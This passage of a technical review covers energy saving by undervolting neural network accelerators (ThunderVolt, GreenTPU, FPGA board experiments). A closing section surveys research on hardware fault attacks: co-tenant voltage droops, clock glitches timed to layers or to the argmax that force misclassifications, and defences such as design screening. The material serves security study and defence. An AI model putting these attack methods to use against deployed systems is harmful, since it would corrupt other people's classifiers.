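The ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels. Simulating one photograph took eight hours on a 40-core server, so for AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues simulated only 32 randomly chosen columns of the array and injected errors into the other 224 at the rates they had observed. They reduced the voltage only for AlexNet's convolutional layers, which account for more than 90% of its computation.

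For each network, ThunderVolt used 256 inputs to find the lowest-energy setting that reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and measured the energy savings on 1,536 other inputs. The array ran at its normal speed throughout, and the accuracy loss stayed within 1%. Adjusting the voltage layer by layer consistently did better than using a single voltage.

The older methods cut energy use by at most about 20%. Letting errors through made accuracy fall sharply as soon as the first ones appeared, at about 90% of the nominal voltage. An ideal detect-and-redo system also saved no more energy below about that voltage. Both methods could remove the array's spare voltage margin but could lower the voltage little further.

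ImageNet benefited less than TIMIT, the other large benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers, so the second-best answer is often close behind the best and a small disturbance can reverse their order. They also combined ThunderVolt with zero-skipping, a common technique that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. ThunderVolt reduces the energy used by the remaining multiplications, and together the two techniques saved between 73% and 89% of the energy.

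The reported savings probably overstate what a complete chip would save. The largest figure in the paper's introduction, 57.75%, is exactly what the $V^2$ rule gives at 65% of the nominal voltage (1 − 0.65² = 0.5775). This suggests that the percentages cover only the array's switching energy and omit the 3.35% of extra power that Zhang and colleagues estimate for the Razor flip-flops. They also estimate that the array uses about 80% of the chip's power, excluding peripherals. Savings of 36% to 56% for the array would then be about 29% to 45% for the chip.

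### Faster error prediction with FATE

Slow simulation also makes it hard to compare alternative designs. In *FATE*, Zhang and Garg, two of ThunderVolt's designers, estimate that a full timing simulation of AlexNet on 256 images would take 384 hours. They propose two ways to shorten it, both of which rely on the MAC units being identical.

The first is DelayNet, a small neural network that predicts how long a MAC operation will take. Its 72-bit input consists of the current and previous activations, the current and previous partial sums, and the weight. Training it on a million examples from full simulations took Zhang and Garg less than ten minutes. Because DelayNet predicts a delay instead of just whether the operation will be late, a designer can reuse it at another clock speed by comparing the same delay with the new deadline.

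The second method is the column sampling already used for AlexNet, which gives an eightfold speed-up. DelayNet was between 3 and 58 times as fast as full simulation, with the largest gain on TIMIT, though its estimates of the error rate were somewhat less accurate. With either method, estimated classification accuracy was within 2% of the full simulation on the three smaller benchmarks. The EnSuRe group's summary gives a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. That figure is plausible if the two gains multiply, but Zhang and Garg measured them separately.

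FATE was used to test a different number format, sign-magnitude, which stores the sign separately. In this format, −3 and 3 differ in only one bit, so a change of sign no longer flips nearly all the high-order bits. With TE-Drop on AlexNet, sign-magnitude saved 18% more energy at the same accuracy.

### Doubts about the simulated savings

The main results for ThunderVolt come from a simulated chip running small or old networks. Zhang and colleagues chose the voltages using 256 inputs, so one percentage point of accuracy is fewer than three inputs, and the choice depended on very few mistakes. They also simulated 50 chips with 5% manufacturing variation and found the same average savings, but they report no tests with voltage droops, which could make many units late at once.

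Razor's hardware overhead appears modest in this design. Only 14 of the 40 flip-flops in each MAC unit need the second sample, because the signals to the others always arrive in time. However, *ReaLM* (2025), a later design for language models, argues that Razor flip-flops usually don't scale well to deep learning accelerators, and checks whole matrix products instead.

A more basic limitation of Razor is that it detects a late signal only if the signal arrives before the second sample. With the transistor values used for the table of voltages and delays above, lowering the voltage to 65% of nominal nearly doubles the delay. A path that just fits into one clock period at the nominal voltage would then take almost two periods, but the shadow element samples after one and a half. Both samples could contain the same old value, and the error would go unnoticed. TE-Drop would then no longer limit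 the size of the error, and uncorrected errors do great damage even at rates as low as 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors they would miss this way. *Challenges and Opportunities* examined the question for an array that runs near the threshold voltage at increasing clock frequencies. The share of errors that Razor missed grew steadily up to 1.7 times the baseline frequency and exponentially beyond that.

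How often this happens depends on how often the slowest paths are used. The exhaustive multiplier test described earlier supports the assumption that slow operations are rare, and real data make them rarer still. Across eight datasets in *Challenges and Opportunities*, an average of about 75% of multiplications involved zeros and could be skipped.

The assumption that errors are rare is weaker closer to the threshold voltage. In *Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*, Nadeem, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) simulated more than 500,000 MAC operations and found that 15% to 20% missed the deadline. They used randomly generated activations, which probably cause more switching than real data with many zeros. Even so, such rates leave little margin for a design that depends on rare errors.

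### A real chip with eight MAC units

Measurements from a real accelerator already existed. Whatmough, Lee and colleagues presented a 28-nanometre chip for small, battery-powered devices at a 2017 circuits conference, and their *DNN Engine* (2018) describes it in more detail. The chip has only eight parallel MAC units (Zhang and colleagues say 16). If each unit were late once in 100,000 operations, at least one of the eight would be late in about 0.008% of cycles, so repeating the late work would have slowed the chip very little at that error rate. However, the chip never repeats work. It uses Razor flip-flops to monitor lateness and several other measures to limit the harm from late signals.

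One of these is the sign-magnitude format for weights, with separate running totals for positive and negative products. Neither total crosses zero, which avoids the long carries caused by a change of sign. When the chip reads a weight from memory, it also clears any bit that Razor flags as late. This may make the weight wrong, but it moves the value towards zero.

The chip uses time borrowing in its arithmetic. The storage element stays open for a short time after the clock tick, so a slightly late sum is still stored correctly. This leaves less time for the next addition, but usually enough, because the path from the running total back through the adder is much shorter than the path through the multiplier.

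At 667 MHz, Whatmough and colleagues cut power by 30% by lowering the voltage from 0.9 V to 0.77 V, where they saw the first timing violation. Lowering it further to 0.715 V cut power by 40% in total while keeping accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images from falling below 98.36%, their limit for acceptable accuracy. The chip tolerated violations in more than 10% of operations. This figure is not directly comparable with ThunderVolt's 10%, because time borrowing lets the chip store many late signals correctly.

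The chip ran an MNIST network with the same layer sizes as the one in ThunderVolt's simulations, where the saving was 56%. The gap between the two savings can't be explained, because the circuits and the ways of counting energy differ too much. Three-quarters of the chip's saving came from using up the guardband, before any signal was late. Tolerating errors added only another ten percentage points, and running at the limit left no margin for sudden disturbances.

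### Predicting late operations

TE-Drop reacts after an operation has been late, while *GreenTPU* (2019) is designed to prevent the error by recognising inputs likely to cause it. Pandey (2021) describes the GreenTPU design in detail in *Embracing Low-Power Systems with Improvement in Security and Energy-Efficiency*. GreenTPU runs at 0.45 V, near the threshold voltage, where slow transistors limit an error-free array to a 67 MHz clock.

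The prediction works because every activation passes through all the units in its row. If a change from one activation to the next makes one unit late, the same change is likely to make units further along the row late too. In simulations with MNIST, Pandey listed the changes that caused errors in each unit, and more than 85% of the entries for a row were also listed for other units in that row.

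When GreenTPU detects an error, it records which bits of the activation changed. For instance, a change from 11110000 to 11110011 gives the pattern 00000011. Each row has a small table of ten patterns. Before each new pair of activations enters the row, the chip checks the table for an exact or close match. If it finds one, it raises the voltage of the units from 0.45 V to 0.65 V as the activation reaches them. GreenTPU still uses TE-Drop for errors it fails to predict.

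This method reduced timing errors about a hundredfold compared with TE-Drop alone. On seven of eight datasets, the array could run at two to three times its baseline clock speed with an average accuracy loss of 3%. Raising the voltage added at most about 6% to energy use. On CIFAR-10, the full table helped no more than a simpler version that stored only one pattern. Pandey attributes this to the great variety of activations in that dataset. A version that raised the voltage only after an error, with no prediction, did little better than TE-Drop.

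The 2019 abstract describes GreenTPU as two to three times as fast as the earlier technique, TE-Drop, but in Pandey's results the gain is relative to the error-free baseline. TE-Drop remained accurate up to 1.4 times that baseline speed, so GreenTPU is probably closer to 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as TE-Drop.

### How later designers have judged TE-Drop

Pandey also points out a weakness of TE-Drop in the last row of the array. A late unit there has no unit below it to take a cycle from, so correcting its error requires extra time. The partial sums are also complete at this row, so any wrong value goes directly into the layer's output. He also objects that errors near the threshold voltage are so frequent that skipping a term for each one removes too much of the calculation.

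Nadeem and colleagues make the same criticism of the accumulated losses. Their design tries to identify slow operations from their inputs and gives them extra clock cycles in advance. Its best version lost an average of 1% accuracy. The design improved energy efficiency by up to 1.55 times and used at least 13% more area.

Zhang and colleagues designed TE-Drop for a fixed clock speed, lowering the voltage and choosing a setting for each layer. Pandey tested it under harder conditions, starting near the threshold voltage and then raising the clock frequency. Pandey's results show that TE-Drop works only in a narrow range near the threshold, but they do not contradict the savings at more moderate voltages.

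Other designers have tried to keep the skipped term. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* (2023) warns that dropping operations can noticeably degrade results, and describes a unit with an extra adder that makes up for the lost product one step later. *Challenges and Opportunities* proposes a way to avoid the loss. In more than 97% of the cases it examined, the addition took less than 30% of the clock cycle, because most of the delay was in the multiplier. The next unit can therefore start multiplying while it waits for the corrected sum, and still add its own product before the clock cycle ends. This increases the area by about 5% and still depends on Razor detecting the error in time. More recent designs such as CREATE, by Xie and colleagues, instead clear results that are too large to be plausible.

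## Image classifiers on three undervolted FPGA boards

In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) undervolted commercial FPGAs running image classifiers of up to 50 layers, and kept lowering the voltage until the chips stopped responding. They added no circuits to detect or correct late results, so any tolerance of errors had to come from the networks. By contrast, ThunderVolt's savings come from simulation, and the chip that Whatmough and colleagues measured had eight MAC units and ran a small digit-recognition network.

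The researchers used three identical ZCU102 development boards from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The board's 16-nanometre chip combines a four-core processor with an FPGA. They placed three copies of Xilinx's ready-made neural network accelerator on the FPGA. Each copy can perform 4,096 operations per cycle at 333 MHz, so the three together can perform about 4 trillion operations per second. The accelerator uses the FPGA's dedicated multiplier blocks, which Chamberlin and colleagues had avoided, and runs them at twice the main clock speed.

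Two of the board's 26 adjustable supply lines matter here, both with a nominal voltage of 0.85 V. One feeds the FPGA's memory blocks, and the other feeds its logic, multipliers and wiring. At the nominal voltage, the chip used 12.59 W on average, more than 99.9% of it on the second line, so Salami and colleagues concentrated on lowering that line's voltage.

### From 0.85 V to the crash

The chips passed through three regions as the voltage fell. From the nominal 0.85 V down to an average of 0.57 V, no network lost any accuracy. This 280 mV guardband is 33% of the nominal voltage, less than the 39% average for FPGAs in the survey by Papadimitriou and colleagues. Below 0.57 V, accuracy fell slowly at first and then exponentially. At 0.54 V, about 63% of nominal, the chips still responded, but the classifiers' answers were effectively random. At any lower voltage, the chips hung.

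The last column of the table gives the accuracy of pure guessing, calculated from the number of possible answers.

| Network | Possible answers | Layers | Size of parameters | Accuracy from 0.85 V to 0.57 V | Accuracy of guessing, as at 0.54 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet | 10 | 6 | 8.7 MB | 86% | 10% |
| GoogleNet | 10 | 21 | 6.6 MB | 91% | 10% |
| AlexNet | 2 (dog or cat) | 8 | 233.2 MB | 92.5% | 50% |
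| ResNet50 | 1,000 | 50 | 102.5 MB | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Inception | 1,000 | 22 | 107.3 MB | 65.1% | 0.1% |

Accuracy thus fell from its full level to that of guessing within 30 mV, about a ninth of the voltage reduction that had had no effect. The lowest safe voltage hardly depended on the network, whereas in Chamberlin's experiment the clock speed at which errors appeared depended strongly on the numbers used. A classifier performs millions or billions of multiplications per image, so any of these networks probably exercises most of the slow paths.

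Below 0.57 V, ResNet and Inception were the most vulnerable networks. Salami and colleagues attribute this to these networks having more parameters. The table doesn't fit that explanation well, because AlexNet's parameters take up more than twice as much space as those of either. ResNet and Inception are also the only networks that choose among 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that a small disturbance changes the result more easily when there are many close alternatives, which seems at least as good an explanation.

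### How much each region saved

Salami and colleagues measured power efficiency in billions of operations per second per watt. Removing the guardband improved it 2.6-fold. Lowering the voltage further, to 0.54 V, at the same clock speed improved it by another 43%, for a total gain of about 3.7-fold.

The two steps save very unequal amounts of power, which is not obvious from these multipliers. If the speed stays the same, the 2.6-fold improvement reduces 12.6 W to about 4.8 W, and the further 43% improvement reduces that to about 3.4 W. Roughly 84% of the watts saved therefore come from the region without errors, and the remaining 16% come from lowering the voltage further, until the classifiers lose all their accuracy.

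Both gains exceed what the $V^2$ rule predicts. The rule predicts a factor of 2.2 for the first step, and leakage that falls faster than $V^2$ could account for the difference. It predicts only 11% for the second step, and leakage seems unlikely to explain the other 32 percentage points over such a small change in voltage. Failing logic may switch less, because when a register keeps an old value after the new one arrives late, the circuits it feeds may have nothing new to compute. Part of the 43% gain would then come from skipped computation.

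The same research group had earlier measured a similar imbalance in memory. *FPGAVolt* (Arslan, 2020) describes an older Xilinx board, the VC707, running a digit-recognition network with its weights in the FPGA's memory blocks. Lowering the memory voltage from 1 V to 0.61 V caused no faults and cut the memory's power from 2.39 W to 0.25 W. Lowering it further to 0.54 V saved another 0.10 W but reduced accuracy from 97.44% to 93.86%. The rest of the chip used 6.47 W throughout, so this second reduction saved only about 1% of the chip's original power.

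Training can sometimes correct for such faults, but it also uses energy. In *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs*, Givaki, Salami and colleagues (2020) injected memory faults recorded on two older boards into simulated training runs. The networks needed about 10% more training iterations on average to reach the same accuracy, and one combination of network and board needed 39% more (61,000 instead of 43,800). Givaki and colleagues expect the lower memory voltage to save at least 10% of the whole system's power, so the average increase in iterations could use up most of the benefit.

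### Slowing the clock as well

A slower clock can prevent errors at lower voltages by giving the signals more time. At each voltage below 0.57 V, Salami and colleagues searched in 25 MHz steps for the fastest clock at which the networks lost no accuracy. The last three columns compare each setting with 0.57 V and 333 MHz.

| Voltage | Fastest clock without accuracy loss | Speed | Power | Power efficiency |
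|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.570 V | 333 MHz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.565 V | 300 MHz | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.560 V | 250 MHz | 83% | 84% | 99% |
| 0.555 V | 250 MHz | 83% | 78% | 106% |
| 0.550 V | 250 MHz | 83% | 75% | 110% |
| 0.545 V | 250 MHz | 83% | 74% | 112% |
| 0.540 V | 200 MHz | 70% | 56% | 125% |

At 0.54 V, all the networks worked normally at 200 MHz, though they were no more accurate than chance at 333 MHz. Slowing the clock lengthened its period from 3 ns to 5 ns, which gave the slow signals enough time to arrive. The recovery is also good evidence that the errors at 333 MHz were timing errors, since a slower clock would not have restored bits lost from memory.

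The slower clock reduces the efficiency gain from 43% to 25%. Lowering the clock frequency cuts power, but it also cuts the number of operations per second, so by itself it does not save switching energy per operation. It also increases the energy lost to leakage, because the same work takes longer. At 0.565 V and 0.560 V, lowering both voltage and frequency made the chip slightly less efficient than at 0.57 V. At the lowest voltage, speed fell by 30% while the clock frequency fell by 40%, probably because the accelerator spends some of its time waiting for external memory, whose speed does not depend on the accelerator's clock.

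Salami and colleagues conclude that 0.57 V at the full clock speed is still the most energy-efficient setting, based on a second measure, GOPs/J, which at 0.54 V falls to 75% of its value at 0.57 V. The name is confusing because a watt is one joule per second, so operations per second per watt already means operations per joule. The published values of the second measure equal the first multiplied by the relative clock speed, so it combines energy and speed. A user who can wait for a fixed number of images to be classified would use about 20% less energy on the chip at 0.54 V and 200 MHz, but the rest of the board would run for longer and could offset some of that reduction.

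### Differences between identical boards

The lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV across the three boards, and the crash voltage by 18 mV. Salami and colleagues suggest process variation as the cause. The 31 mV spread is small compared with the guardband but about as large as the region between the first errors and the crash, so a voltage that is safe on the best board could reduce accuracy on the worst one to near chance. Operators therefore have to calibrate each board to work in that region, but they can trim the guardband with a common voltage slightly above the worst board's lowest safe voltage. The spread across all boards of this model is probably wider than these three samples show.

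Arslan found larger differences between two identical boards of another older model, the KC705. Memory faults began at 0.61 V on one and 0.57 V on the other, the fault rates differed more than fourfold, and the faults occurred in entirely different places. But the pattern on any one board was stable. In 100 repeated tests on the VC707 at the same voltage and temperature, the number and location of the faults barely changed. More than a third of its memory blocks had no faults even at the crash voltage. The group therefore placed the most sensitive weights, those in the deeper layers, in the most robust blocks. This placement is useful only on the board whose faults were mapped.

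### Heat, shorter numbers and pruning

Undervolted boards made fewer errors when they were warm. Salami and colleagues varied the fan speed to run GoogleNet at temperatures from 34 °C to 52 °C, and below 0.57 V its accuracy was higher at higher temperatures. At 50 °C, running at 0.565 V caused almost no accuracy loss. Heat often slows a chip at normal voltages, but it also lowers the transistors' threshold voltage. When the supply voltage is close to the threshold, this speeds up the logic enough to outweigh the slowing effects.

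Raising the temperature from 34 °C to 52 °C increased power by only 0.46% at 0.85 V and 0.15% at 0.65 V. It did not noticeably change the size of the guardband, but this temperature range is narrow, and running hot shortens a chip's life. For an undervolted board outdoors, cold may be more dangerous than heat, because a voltage chosen when the board is warm may be too low when it is cold.

Quantization, a common way of shrinking a network, stores its numbers with fewer bits. Salami and colleagues compared an 8-bit version of VGGNet with 7-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit versions. Using fewer bits made the chip more efficient but increased the accuracy loss below the guardband. Using three bits or fewer substantially reduced accuracy even at the nominal voltage.

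Pruning removes connections that contribute little to the result. The pruned VGGNet needed fewer operations and was more efficient at every voltage, but it lost more accuracy to undervolting faults and crashed at 0.555 V instead of 0.54 V. It probably lost more accuracy because pruning removes redundancy that would otherwise dilute an error, but this does not explain the earlier crash. Both techniques can be combined with removing the guardband without losing more accuracy than the techniques themselves lose, and they conflict with undervolting only at voltages low enough to cause errors.

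### Adjusting the voltage while the chip runs

An operator who permanently removes the guardband based on one calibration assumes that cold, ageing and voltage droops will never require that margin. Adjusting the voltage as conditions change is safer.

*VolTune* (Ben Ahmed, Hirofuchi and Fukai, 2026) implements a controller for this purpose inside the FPGA on a KC705 board. The controller sends commands to the board's voltage regulator over a two-wire connection. It selects a supply line, lowers the thresholds at which the regulator would report a fault, and then sets the new voltage. Changing from 1.0 V to 0.5 V takes 2.3 ms. The controller uses about 1.5% of the FPGA's lookup tables and adds an estimated 0.015 W. A version that runs as software on a small processor inside the FPGA is easier to modify but uses 57.5% of the memory blocks, which a neural network accelerator would usually need.

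At 333 MHz, 2.3 ms is more than 750,000 clock cycles. A voltage change that takes this long can follow a change in temperature but is far too slow to react to a droop. It could also be too slow for ThunderVolt, which sets a separate voltage for each layer, if the layers finish quickly, though smaller voltage changes take less time.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues tested the controller on a data link between two boards, not on a neural network. They lowered the supply voltage of the link's analogue circuits in steps of 1 mV while sending 10 GB of data at 10 gigabits per second. The first errors appeared at about 0.869 V, when power had fallen by 28.4%. Accepting a bit error rate of one in a million allowed a voltage of about 0.864 V and raised the power saving to 29.3%. Near 0.80 V, much of the data stopped arriving. The link showed the same steep boundary as the ZCU102, but an analogue receiver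 fails for different reasons than an adder whose carry arrives late, so this result supports the ZCU102 findings only by analogy.

A controller also needs a way to detect when the voltage is too low. VolTune changes the voltage but leaves error detection to the application. The self-checking array in *SCISSORS* both detects errors and changes the voltage, and it also adjusts for the effect of temperature on delay. Its checks can also reveal errors from memory and supporting circuits.

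### Margins in newer and purpose-made chips

Some of the unused margin in 2020 depended on which grade of chip the customer bought. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Data Sheet* (2025) covers the chip family on the ZCU102. AMD rates the grade on that board only at 0.85 V, but it rates two other grades at both 0.85 V and 0.72 V. The lower voltage is a reduction of 130 mV, nearly half of the guardband that Salami and colleagues measured, and by the $V^2$ rule it cuts switching power by 28%. AMD guarantees that those two grades work at 0.72 V, though presumably at a slower rated clock speed.

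Nominal voltages start lower on the newer Versal chips. AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Data Sheet* (2026) gives 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 V for the programmable logic, depending on the version. One low-power grade requires the system to start at 0.725 V, drop to 0.700 V when the chip warms above 25 °C, and return to 0.725 V if it cools below 10 °C. AMD thus relies on the same effect that made the warm ZCU102 boards more accurate, and already uses a small part of the margin. The data sheet does not give the voltage at which these chips start to fail, so the 33% guardband may not apply to them.

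The size of a guardband also depends on the circuit and its clock. The slack allows a lower voltage or, as in Chamberlin's overclocked array, a higher clock speed. In *A high-level approach for energy efficiency improvement of FPGAs by voltage trimming*, Safarpour and Xun used some of the margin for each. On two boards of another older model, they halved the energy used by a matrix multiplier and a small neural network while running them at 2.5 times the clock speed that the design software specified.

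FPGAs may have especially wide voltage margins, because the manufacturer has to guarantee a voltage for whatever circuit the customer loads. Whatmough and colleagues' purpose-made chip had a much narrower margin, about 14% of nominal, but most of its power saving still came from that margin. GPUs also have useful margins. In *Shavette*, Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues (2024) cut an AMD GPU's energy use by 18% to 25% without losing accuracy.

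ThunderVolt is the main exception, since much of its simulated saving came after errors began. Its TE-Drop technique limits the damage from each late result, whereas an ordinary FPGA accelerator passes the wrong number on. Salami and colleagues leave ways of handling faults at full clock speed to future work. Without such methods, an operator of boards like theirs has little reason to go below the lowest safe voltage at full speed.

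## Voltage attacks and clock glitches on FPGA accelerators

Salami and colleagues lowered the voltage of their own boards, but on an FPGA shared by several users, one user's circuit could pull down the voltage of another's. In 2020, Boutros and colleagues tested such an attack on an image classifier, which lost no accuracy at its rated clock speed. Researchers who disturbed the clock signal instead made similar classifiers give wrong answers almost every time. The results differed largely because the signals were late by different amounts and belonged to different parts of the calculation.

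### Two tenants on one power supply

A cloud provider could rent out parts of one FPGA to several customers, or tenants, at once. In the threat model that Boutros and colleagues use, each tenant fills a separate region of the chip with its own circuit, while the provider's circuits handle the connections to memory and the network. The attacker is a tenant who has no physical access to the board and knows nothing about the victim's neural network. But the attacker's and victim's regions draw current through the same power wiring.

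If the attacker's circuit draws a current $I$, the voltage that reaches the victim falls by roughly

$$V_{drop} = IR + L\frac{dI}{dt}$$

where $R$ is the resistance of the shared wiring and $L$ its inductance. These are the same steady drop and brief dip that a chip's own activity can cause, but here a neighbour's activity makes the victim's signals late. Capacitors on the board and the chip supply some of the missing current, but they help less at a distance, so the droop varies across the chip.

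Boutros and colleagues worked with a Stratix 10, a large Intel FPGA for data centres. They began with simple test circuits that record whether a signal arrives late. With no attack, the margin left by the design software averaged 13% of the slowest path's delay and ranged from 5% to 21%. During an attack, some signals arrived late even at clock speeds the software had rated as safe. When the researchers turned on too much of their most power-hungry circuit, the whole board crashed and they had to switch the server off and on again. Such a crash interrupts the victim's service but does not produce wrong answers.

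### An accelerator that kept its accuracy

They then replaced the test circuits with an accelerator running MobileNet-V1, a compact image classifier, using 16-bit numbers. At its rated clock speed of 540 MHz, the accelerator classified 1,652 images per second with 71.7% accuracy. The researchers tried clock speeds from 500 to 750 MHz. At each speed, the accelerator classified the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with the attacker's circuit off and once with it on.

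At 540 MHz, the strongest attack did not reduce accuracy. Without an attack, the clock could run 27% faster than its rating in one build of the design and 31% faster in another before accuracy fell. Under the strongest attack, it could still run 18% faster. Boutros and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the network's resilience, because the 27% to 31% margin without an attack is well above the margin they had found in the test circuits.

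Their own measurements of the numerical outputs suggest a more ordinary explanation. A classifier ends with a list of scores, one for each class, and the highest score determines the label. An error can change many scores without changing which one is highest, so accuracy alone would not reveal it. The researchers therefore compared the scores at each clock speed, $P_f$, with those at 540 MHz, $P_s$, by treating both lists as arrows in space and taking the angle between them:

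$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{P_s \cdot P_f}{\lVert P_s\rVert\,\lVert P_f\rVert}\right)$$

The printed formula leaves out the arccosine, but the published angles are in degrees. Suppose the correct scores for three classes are 8, 3 and 1, and timing errors turn them into 7, 5 and 1. The label stays the same, but the angle is about 15°. An angle of 90° means the two lists are essentially unrelated. The published values are averages over all 50,000 images, so an average of 9° could come from small errors in every image or from completely wrong scores in one image in ten.

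Boutros and colleagues give 690 MHz in one build and 680 to 710 MHz in the other as examples of clock speeds at which errors left accuracy unaffected. Those ranges end almost exactly where safe overclocking ends. At lower clock speeds the scores apparently stayed the same, so the network had no errors to tolerate. If so, its resilience accounted for about 10 MHz of the 150 MHz total gain in one build and 40 MHz of the 170 MHz gain in the other. The rest was timing slack, like the guardband of the ZCU102 boards. This slack may be wider than in the test circuits because real data seldom use an accelerator's slowest paths.

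The same reasoning applies to the attack. In the build with the strongest attacker, the highest safe clock fell from about 710 to 640 MHz, which means the critical signals became roughly 11% slower. Without the attack, they had more than 20% to spare at the rated clock of 540 MHz. The classifier probably kept its accuracy at that clock because few or no errors occurred, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a network withstands them.

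At higher clock speeds, the attack kept the accelerator from finishing the 50,000 images, a failure that is easier to notice than a wrong label. This happened above 680 MHz with one attacker and above 650 MHz under the strongest attack, because signals in the control logic arrived late. A network's tolerance for arithmetic errors does not extend to that logic. Under the strongest attack, runs stopped finishing only about 10 MHz above the highest safe clock speed, so this tolerance would have been of little use.

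The slack will also shrink as transistors wear, so Boutros and colleagues, who used a new card, expect attacks to become more severe as it ages. They tested only one network and suggest repeating the experiment with pruned networks and numbers with fewer bits, both of which made the ZCU102 boards more sensitive to errors.

### Glitches in the clock signal

A clock glitch makes a clock edge arrive early, which gives every signal in the affected circuit less time to settle in that cycle, even though the voltage stays the same. This can be much more severe than a voltage droop, because an attacker who causes a droop by drawing current can slow the victim circuit only so far before the board crashes.

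However, the attacker needs some control over the victim's clock, which usually means physical access to the device or to the circuit that generates the clock. A tenant on a shared FPGA would not normally have that access. In the shared setup that Luo and colleagues built for DeepStrike, for example, the tenants had separate clock sources.

In *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) applied clock glitches to an accelerator on a Xilinx FPGA. They tested nine ImageNet classifiers without using any knowledge of the networks. With glitches in 10% of the computation cycles, eight of the nine misclassified more than 98% of images, close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the researchers used knowledge of the network and its inputs, they needed glitches in at most 1.7%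 of cycles to make ResNet50 misclassify every test image.

Glitches in 10% of cycles can do extensive damage because all the multipliers work in every cycle, so one early clock tick can corrupt thousands of results at once. In the ThunderVolt simulations, letting errors through ruined a layer's output when only 0.01% of MAC operations were late. If each glitch made just 1% of operations late, glitches in 10% of cycles would produce ten times that error rate. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks and defences, report that in the same experiments glitches in about 0.1% of cycles reduced accuracy significantly.

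Sums corrupted by the glitches disappear when the run ends, so the owner could inspect the network afterwards and find nothing wrong with it. An attack that changes stored weights, by contrast, leaves evidence in memory and affects every later image.

### Why the moment of the error matters

Lee and colleagues point out that small random disturbances rarely do much harm to a neural network, so an attacker has to find the most damaging faults. One way is to time the faults to hit a particular layer. Luo and colleagues did this with voltage droops on a small Xilinx board running LeNet-5, an early digit-recognition network, which had an accuracy of 96.17%. Each layer draws current in a characteristic pattern, so the attacker can place a sensor elsewhere on the chip, infer from the voltage which layer is running, and cause droops only during the targeted layer.

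Accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points when the droops occurred while the second convolutional layer was running. The same number of droops at random moments reduced accuracy much less. A neighbour can therefore reduce a classifier's accuracy through the power supply alone, though the classifier still identified more than 80% of the digits correctly under the most effective attack.

In *Derailed*, Ordoñez and Yang used clock glitches to find the most sensitive moment in three larger networks. They used the same type of ready-made Xilinx accelerator that Salami and colleagues had undervolted. They caused one brief glitch per run, at thousands of different moments across the runs. Accuracy on a sample of 300 images always fell most when the glitch came near the end of the calculation, while the accelerator was computing the final scores.

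| Network | Lowest accuracy after one brief glitch | Images pushed into the attacker's chosen group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 20% | 81% |
| ResNet50 | 10% | 93% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15% | 92% |

Errors in earlier layers can disappear at many points before the output. ReLU removes the negative ones, pooling condenses several values into one, and the network repeats these steps several times. An error in the last layer directly affects the scores. MobileNetV2 is closely related to the network that withstood the strongest voltage attack at its rated clock, which suggests the kind of fault mattered more than the kind of network.

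The last column of the table comes from a second experiment with 30,000 images. The accelerator computes the final scores in a fixed order, up to 16 classes at a time, so each glitch disturbs one group of scores. Without a glitch, a group of 16 would receive about 1.6% of the predictions. Ordoñez and Yang found that the disturbed scores moved both up and down, but the upward errors caused most of the label changes. Raising any wrong class's score above all the others changes the label, while lowering a score matters only if that class would have won. The attackers could choose the group but not the exact class within it.

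Luo and colleagues found that a convolutional layer was the most vulnerable, not the network's last layer. Their attack used up to thousands of voltage droops, and more droops can occur during a layer that takes longer to run. Their fully connected layers also do simpler calculations than the convolutional ones. So the most sensitive layer seems to depend on the accelerator and the attack as well as the network.

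### Faults in the final comparison

A clock glitch can cause an accelerator to output the wrong label even when all the multiplications are correct. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) aimed a single clock glitch at the argmax, the step that finds the highest score. A simple argmax circuit checks the scores one by one and stores the highest so far. If the scores are 2, 9 and 4, and the circuit fails to store the 9, it returns the class with a score of 4.

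The glitch made an FPGA accelerator skip one chosen class in 80% to 87% of attempts, without causing errors in the other classes. A network's error tolerance doesn't protect against this, because the comparison has no redundancy to compensate for a wrong result.

Malik and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These figures probably apply only to images of the targeted class, because subtracting 87 and 80 from 94.7 gives 7.7 and 14.7, and an attack that doesn't affect the other classes could not lower overall accuracy that much. If the network classifies ten equally common digits, overall accuracy would fall by only eight or nine percentage points. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy might mistake this for a minor fault, even though the network would misclassify over 85% of the images of one digit.

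### Screening and separating tenants

Cloud providers can check each customer's design for structures known to waste power before loading it onto a chip, as Amazon does for its rented FPGAs. *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier, 2021) compares the problem to computer viruses, because attackers keep finding new designs that pass the existing checks. The circuits in the strongest attack on MobileNet-V1 would also have passed. In *PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026), the attacking circuit is itself a neural network accelerator. It passes the manufacturer's design checks and causes timing errors in neighbouring circuits only when it receives certain inputs.

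Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoopBreaker* that stricter checks may force customers to reveal trade secrets in their designs. Innocent designs can also cause errors. Many circuits save power by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, and Boutros and colleagues warn that restarting a large part at once could cause a voltage droop strong enough to produce errors in the same design or a neighboring one.

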